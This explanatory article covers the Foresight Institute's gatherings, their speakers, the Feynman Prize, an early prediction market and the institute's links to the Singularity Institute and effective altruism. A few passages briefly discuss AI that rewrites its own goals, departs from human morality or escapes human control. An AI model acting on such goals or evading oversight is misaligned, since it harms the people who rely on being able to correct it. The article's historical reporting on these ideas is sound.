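In its 2026 call for grant applications, the institute takes up the same question and suggests keeping humans in control where this improves results, where responsibility or legitimacy requires it despite some drawbacks, and where people could not take control back later. The last two conditions would still apply in Sandberg's future, even if human decisions no longer improved efficiency. The institute also warns against "oversight theatre", in which a person appears to be in charge but has no real influence.

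Greg Wayne gave a talk in London called "Situated, Universal AI Assistants". A universal assistant is a single AI system that can help with almost any task, and a situated one takes its user's surroundings into account. The Foresight Institute lists the recording only by title and speaker. The more decisions people hand to such assistants, the more it matters whose instructions the assistants follow. The title of Jesse Posner's December talk, "Fiduciary AI", uses a legal term for someone who must act in a client's interest.

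### Brains, ageing, molecules and space

Neurotechnology includes devices that read or change brain activity. The institute announced that Sergey Stavisky of UC Davis would speak in London about implants that help people with paralysis move and communicate. Its November list included staff from the neurotechnology companies Neuralink, Paradromics and Merge. A more distant aim is to simulate an entire brain on a computer.

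Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, gave the talk *Technological Path to Whole Brain Simulation*, recorded in December 2025. He had given a talk with almost the same title at the institute's neurotechnology workshop two months earlier. He explains the main steps in his publications.

The first is to map the brain in enough detail. *Tools for Analyzing, Repairing, and Simulating the Brain* (Boyden, 2024) describes expansion microscopy, in which researchers fill a piece of tissue with a gel that swells in water. The swelling moves the tissue's parts apart evenly until an ordinary microscope can distinguish them.

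A map of the connections between neurons doesn't show how each cell behaves, so Boyden and Kording (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, propose studying whole brains from the molecules up, to learn how molecules produce a neuron's activity and how neurons together produce behaviour. They would start with *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Scientists published a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, but the diagram did not show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, or how strongly.

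The last step is to put these measurements into a simulation and compare it with the living animal. Boyden's group wants to begin with worms and fish and eventually reach the human brain, according to the Foresight Institute's *Ed Boyden*. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, nearly 300 million times as many as the worm. A successful worm simulation would show that the method can work, but not that anyone could afford to repeat it at human scale. AI may help with this. At the same weekend, Viren Jain of Google spoke about using it in connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring.

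Longevity research tries to slow or reverse ageing. The institute groups it with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. The December talks included one by John Hallman of OpenAI and Rico Meinl of the biotechnology company Retro on speeding up the life sciences, and one by Sonia Arrison on lobbying for longevity.

William Shih of Harvard represented molecular manufacturing in London with his talk *What Can We Build with DNA*. *Namita Sarraf on using DNA as a building block*, from Harvard's Wyss Institute, where Shih is on the faculty, compares building with DNA to building with LEGO. Researchers ignore the genetic information in DNA and use the fact that a strand sticks to a matching sequence. They can choose sequences that make the strands assemble themselves into a planned shape. This gives precise control over very small structures,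 but it is still far from Drexler's desktop factory.

Ariel Ekblaw of the Aurelia Institute spoke in December about self-assembly on a much larger scale, in structures that put themselves together in space. The Foresight Institute announced a speaker from the satellite company Planet Labs for November, as well as a tour of LongShot, which is developing a gun to launch cargo into space.

The funding sessions cover research that universities and investors both tend to neglect. In December, Anastasia Gamick of Convergent Research spoke on focused research organisations, nonprofit teams set up for a limited time to build one tool or dataset that many scientists need. These projects are often too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Other recorded talks covered private investment and philanthropy. Ant Rowstron and Ilan Gur of the British agency ARIA appeared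 in a fireside chat.

### What existential hope asks people to do

The institute started its existential hope project to collect descriptions of futures that are both good and possible, so that more people would work towards them. Participants describe such a future, then work backwards, asking which developments it would need and what could get in the way.

Siméon Campos, who runs the AI risk organisation SaferAI, gave an example on the Foresight Institute's podcast. In *Governing AI for Good*, the good outcome is safe AGI, which he thinks could prevent a catastrophe and lead to a "eucatastrophe", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. This future needs, among other things, a reliable way for outsiders to audit AI systems and manage their risks, which SaferAI works on. A group doing the exercise might then list obstacles, such as developers who refuse to let auditors in,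 and look for someone who could remove those obstacles.

Speakers at the weekends have also addressed the subject in ordinary talks. The December session was to feature the podcaster Liv Boeree and the neuroscientist David Eagleman, whose recorded talk was about how AI might make people better. Talks like these can make a good future easier to imagine, but describing one doesn't make it more likely, so they are most useful when they end with a task that someone in the room can start on.

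### Who is on stage

The main-track speaker list for November 2026 had 34 names, with more to come. The table counts each person once, by the employer listed next to their name. Grantmaking organisations count as nonprofits, and "AI companies" means developers of leading general-purpose models.

| Type of employer | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 13 |
| Other companies, mostly startups | 11 |
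| Investment firms | 4 |
| AI companies | 3 |
| Public research agencies | 2 |
| Universities | 1 |

Three of the 13 nonprofit speakers work for the Foresight Institute. The AI companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with one speaker each, and both agency speakers work for ARIA. A few employers are hard to classify, but classifying them differently would not change the overall pattern.

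At least ten of the 34 work for organisations that make grants or investments. Their presence may be more useful than the talks to a founder or researcher looking for funding. The list also includes people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Human Rights Foundation, who are likely to ask awkward questions about technology and power, but nobody from a regulator.

Having only one university speaker is surprising for an event advertised as bringing together "frontier academics". Most of the academics in November were on a separate list of fellows and grantees, where 8 of 25 people had a university affiliation. In London, by contrast, about a third of the 77 listed speakers and community partners came from universities, although the list does not show which of them gave a talk.

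## Its place among futurists and what has come of it

For September 2000 the institute announced talks by Vernor Vinge, Eric Drexler, John Gilmore, Peter Thiel, Eliezer Yudkowsky and possibly Marvin Minsky, all at one hotel in Palo Alto. Several of them became much better known later, but the programme doesn't show that the Gathering contributed to what they did next. It was marked "subject to many changes at any time" and listed Minsky only as "probable", and even if everyone came, they may not have spoken to one another. The programme is better evidence of what the organisers thought these people had in common.

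### Who was to speak, and why

The nanotechnologists had practical reasons to come. Jim Von Ehr's company, Zyvex, was hiring, and the Foresight Institute told members to bring him their résumés. Neil Jacobstein, who drafted the institute's safety guidelines, was to explain how to prevent accidents and abuse.

The novelist Vinge coined the term "singularity", according to the programme. His Friday seminar was already full, and he was to speak again on Sunday morning. John Smart of SingularityWatch planned to argue that people should take the idea seriously at once.

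Gilmore represented the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. He saw nanotechnology as a reason to fix faults in society's systems before they did more damage. A panel on patents and copyright discussed one such fault, the monopolies that companies were getting on scientific discoveries and obvious inventions.

The entrepreneurs included Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who wanted to free money from controls, especially in developing countries. Another, Jim McCoy, was to present Mojo Nation, a system for trading files privately that had its own store of value.

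These people agreed that large changes were coming but disagreed about how fast they wanted them to come. Jacobstein's talk was about giving the benefits of nanotechnology time to arrive safely. Yudkowsky wanted machine intelligence as soon as possible.

The Foresight Institute's Senior Associates Gathering in May 2000 attracted people worried about new technology as well as enthusiasts. Photographs in the institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) show Drexler, the investor Steve Jurvetson, the open-source advocate Eric Raymond and Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems there. Joy had just published a widely read warning that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could end the human species.

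### The Singularity Institute

The Gatherings' best-documented connection is with early work on AI safety. In May 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, published a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", a paper on building a "seed" AI that could understand and rewrite its own source code. In his announcement on *Name This Server!*, the Foresight Institute's community news page, he said he might revise the paper again before the conference. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology of his organisation, quotes a description of this version as "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering".

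The Gathering also had a session, led by Peter Voss, on the dangers of such a machine. According to the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), participants were to assume that human-level AI would probably arrive within 5 to 30 years, and that it could then improve its own intelligence and rewrite its main goals.

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, went to the May meeting and reported on it to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who wanted technology to transform human life. In *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, Atkins (2000) called the meeting "great" for networking and funding but said he had learned little. Most participants seemed to him less informed than people on the list, and surprisingly conservative. He added, in a passage that survives in a reply to his message, that very few wanted to speed up the singularity and that the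 institute seemed to be staying focused on nanotechnology.

Two months later Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky had met on the Extropians list, not at the Gathering, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia article. Atkins's disappointment may have helped persuade him that AI needed its own organisation, but he doesn't say so in his message.

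The September programme introduced the new organisation and said Yudkowsky would explain how to make machine intelligence happen sooner, "because in his view we need it right now". He had released another version of his paper on 7 September, the day before the weekend began.

The following April, the Gathering included an interest group on the singularity. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* advertised it alongside Yudkowsky's announcement that the Singularity Institute could now accept tax-deductible donations. The talk on how things could go horribly wrong took place the same weekend. The Future of Humanity Institute names no speaker, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom very probably gave the talk, because the "bangs, whimpers, shrieks, and crunches" in its title are the categories in his 2002 paper on existential risks.

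Drexler publicly supported the new organisation. His endorsement appears in the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky's book-length proposal for designing AI with reliably benevolent goals. The organisation also issued guidelines for AI projects, which *Yudkowsky* compares to the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology.

By May 2003 Yudkowsky was emphasising danger. The Foresight Institute announced that he would discuss a major risk from the sudden jump in computing power that nanotechnology was expected to bring. The programme gives no details of how the jump would cause harm, but the usual argument is that very cheap computing would let people create a powerful AI by trial and error before anyone knew how to make it safe.

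According to Timelines, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Gatherings took place in those years, and Voss's session had raised a similar danger, but Timelines does not attribute his change of mind to them.

The older view stayed on the Singularity Institute's website for years. In 2006 a reader commenting on Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* quoted the site's promise "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity" and asked why people who feared a disaster would want to hurry it. Tyler Emerson, the organisation's director, replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He said the aim was to find out whether a safe design was possible and to build it only if it was.

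Thiel and Yudkowsky were both due to speak on 10 September 2000, at 1.30 pm and 3.45 pm respectively, but it is easy to read too much into this. Thiel later became one of the Singularity Institute's most important donors, but Timelines dates the start of his support to December 2005, when he agreed to match up to $100,000 in donations. Emerson said that Thiel got involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. Neither source mentions the September 2000 meeting.

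### A prize and a betting market

The Feynman Grand Prize is the clearest result of any Gathering. According to the Foresight Institute, Marc Arnold of Angel Technologies and Jim Von Ehr founded it at the 1995 meeting. It offers $250,000 to the first team to build both a working robotic arm and a working computing device at the nanometre scale. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes* describes it as "yet to be claimed". The Grand Prize is separate from the annual Feynman Prizes for published research. Two winners of the annual prizes, Fraser Stoddart and David Baker, later won Nobel Prizes.

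Even unclaimed, the prize could have been useful by setting researchers a clear target, but the prize page gives no example of anyone who worked on an arm or a computer because of it.

At the 1999 weekend, members could bet real money on when someone would win. The method, "idea futures", was the economist Robin Hanson's. He ran the market in 2000 with Ken Kittlitz and Chris Hibbert. A trader buys a coupon that pays $1, say, if a prediction comes true. If the highest offer for it is 25 cents and the lowest price at which anyone will sell is 30, the market puts the chance at 25 to 30%. The Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) gives the odds after each of the first two meetings:

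| Grand Prize won by | Odds after the 1999 meeting | Odds after the May 2000 meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15–18% | 25–30% | Not won |
| 2015 | 30–40% | 40–50% | Not won |
| 2020 | 60–65% | 65–75% | Not won |

The members became more optimistic between the meetings, and they were wrong. That doesn't prove the market odds were bad, since even in 2000 they implied at least a one-in-four chance that nobody would win by 2020. The three bets also depended on the same event, so they count as little more than one test.

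The market was small, too. Members added only $1,300 in 2000, and a single buyer who was nearly certain that an award would be made by 2015 bought every available coupon priced below 90% of its payout. Other traders then pushed the prices back down.

Two new bets came out of an evening discussion about AI. One gave a 52 to 55% chance that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload, a copy of a particular person's brain. Today's AI systems learn from data instead, and nobody has uploaded a human brain, so this forecast looks wrong as well. The other put the chance of an upload before 2030 at 20 to 60%, a range too wide to be of much use.

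Hanson also wanted to know whether the world economy would double between 2025 and 2030, which would take about 15% annual growth. Traders gave this a 25 to 50% chance. The bet was a sensible way to test talk of a singularity, because it replaced a vague prediction with a number anyone can check.

These markets predated the Gathering. Hanson had proposed them in the institute's newsletter in 1990, and The Times of India (1998) reported that a version funded by the Alberta Research Council opened in 1994 and became the Foresight Exchange two years later. The 1999 weekend added real money and a group of people who cared about the answers.

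### Jobs, startups and partnerships

The Foresight Institute says that its weekends lead to startups, funding and partnerships. It has tried to arrange such results since at least 2003, when it invited newcomers to say on Friday evening whether they wanted a job, a partner, a co-author or money for a startup, so that the organisers could try to help by Sunday at 5 pm.

Named successes are rare. The best example is in a photo caption, apparently from the 1998 Gathering, where the Foresight Institute says Anthon van der Neut took a job at Riverlands after meeting its chief executive, Walter De Brouwer, at an earlier members' event. A weaker example is Libraria, which made software for designing molecules. Its president was a member, and by 2003 several other members had invested in it or worked with it, but the institute does not say where they met.

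Other meetings produced work rather than deals. In 2007 Miguel Aznar led two sessions on what everyone should know about nanotechnology. His group chose questions that a 12- or 13-year-old could understand and filled several flipcharts with answers. In KnowledgeContext's *Nanotechnology Literacy* (2007), he wrote that they needed several more hours and would then have to turn the answers into classroom activities. A group can probably start such work in an afternoon, but someone typically has to finish it at home.

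It is also hard to know what would have happened without the gatherings. Arnold and Von Ehr already had money and an interest in nanotechnology, and they could have agreed on a prize at the institute's research conference, held in the same month as the 1995 Gathering. Many of the institute's first members already knew one another from the L5 Society, which campaigned for settlements in space.

The writer Damien Broderick gives an example from May 2000. In *extropian sociality*, Broderick (2000) says he was delighted to meet Yudkowsky ("finally"), Hanson and others from the Extropians list. Another member of the circle, Robert Bradbury, had paid for Broderick's flight halfway round the world. The event brought them together in person, but they were already part of the same network.

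A list of successful attendees therefore can't show whether the event helped them, because an event that attracts founders and investors will have successful attendees even if it does nothing for them. The institute could find out more by asking attendees before a weekend whom they already know, and a year later which new contacts led to money or work. It could also compare them with similar people who wanted to come but found the event sold out.

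A fairer test would use random selection. If more qualified people apply for cheap tickets than the institute can admit, it could draw lots and follow both those admitted and those turned away. It could also randomise some of the one-to-one meetings it already arranges and see whether those pairs work together more often than other pairs. With about 300 people at a weekend, one edition might show little, but combining the results of several could show more.

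### The Singularity Summit and its successors

The Singularity Summit, held from 2006 to 2012, is the event most closely related to the older Gatherings. Of the 21 people named on the September 2000 programme, seven later spoke at a Summit: Drexler, Jacobstein, Peterson, Smart, Thiel, Vinge and Yudkowsky. Five of them were among the 14 speakers at the first Summit, advertised for May 2006 in the announcement *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The Foresight Institute's *Announcements for May 29-31, 1998, Senior Associate Gathering* (1998) also lists Jacobstein, the forecaster Paul Saffo, the novelist David Brin and the nanotechnologist Josh Hall, all later Summit speakers.

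The Gatherings served a closed circle of donors who cared mainly about nanotechnology, while the Summit presented machine intelligence to the public. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put attendance at the second Summit at about 600, three times what the institute planned for its largest Gatherings.

In 2006, Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for longer lives, thought the Singularity Institute was set to copy "the Foresight model" of attracting interest and investment to a field. This is one observer's comparison, but the shared speakers make it plausible.

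The Summit and Vision Weekend continued to draw some of the same people. Yudkowsky, Steve Omohundro and Ben Goertzel spoke at the Summit in September 2007 and led sessions at Vision Weekend two months later. According to the Foresight Institute's *2007 Vision Weekend main page* (2007), Yudkowsky's session was about "Rational & Irrational Altruism" and the biases of futurist activists.

That subject later became central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its main conference, EA Global, inherited some features of the Summit, according to Timelines. Amy Willey Labenz, who produced the Summits from 2010 to 2012, later organised EA Global in some years. Vision Weekend therefore resembles EA Global, though neither conference grew directly out of the other.

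Today the two communities share an interest in AI safety, and the EA Forum has a topic page, *Foresight Institute*, that collects posts about the organisation. But effective altruists start by comparing problems, and may conclude that a technology is not worth anyone's time. Participants in Vision Weekend are less likely to reach that conclusion because they start with a set of technologies and ask how to make them go well.

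The weekend may have more in common with the "progress" community, whose members study why science and economies advance and how to speed them up. Both hold discussions on new ways to fund research. Nobody seems to have counted how many people attend both Vision Weekend and the progress community's events.

### Critics and independent accounts

Few outsiders have written about the weekends, partly because the early ones were off the record. Praise is easier to find, but it often comes from people connected with the event. In 2004 the Foresight Institute advertised it with five named testimonials, four of them from people on the previous year's list of speakers. The same advertisement lists KurzweilAI, which later reviewed the 2007 weekend favourably, as a media sponsor. Brian Atkins's mixed report from 2000 is especially useful because he had no obvious reason to flatter or attack the institute.

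Most critics have objected to the ideas rather than the meetings. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) called the institute's November 1998 research conference, which had a Nobel laureate as keynote speaker, a "raging success", but asked whether the science would leave Drexler behind. The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block thought science fiction had too much influence on Drexler and the futurists around him. He wanted researchers to distance themselves from this "giggle factor".

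After *Scientific American* published a sceptical article in 1996, the Foresight Institute posted a detailed response online. The institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* also points readers to a correction by the magazine.

It also gave space to at least one serious sceptic, Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, whom the Foresight Institute (2007) featured on its page for that year's weekend. Jones argued in his book *Soft Machines* that molecules constantly jostle very small machines and that surfaces at that scale stick together. Living cells exploit these conditions, so he expected more from designs that imitate biology than from Drexler's rigid parts. Drexler's answer was to make the parts stiff and run them in a vacuum.

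Neither Drexler nor Jones has a desktop factory to settle the argument, but practical work has gone further on Jones's side. The Foresight Institute itself gave William Shih its 2017 Feynman Prize for building with DNA. Drexler's supporters can reply that his own plan began with proteins, and that machines made of soft materials may eventually build machines made of hard ones.

Jones later extended his criticism to the wider movement. In Singularity Weblog's *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism*, he discusses his book on what he calls the "delusion" of escaping human limits through technology. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of such hopes, covered a panel at that year's Singularity Summit where Thiel and Yudkowsky talked about saving the world. After another conference, one of the journal's writers contrasted the participants' "pristine vision" with their ordinary human lives.

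That contrast is a weak objection to the ideas, which could be right whoever holds them, but a better warning about the meetings. People who share a hope enjoy discussing it together, and may mistake their agreement for evidence. The 1999 betting market was a good remedy, because it made members bet on their hopes and let anyone who disagreed profit by betting against them.
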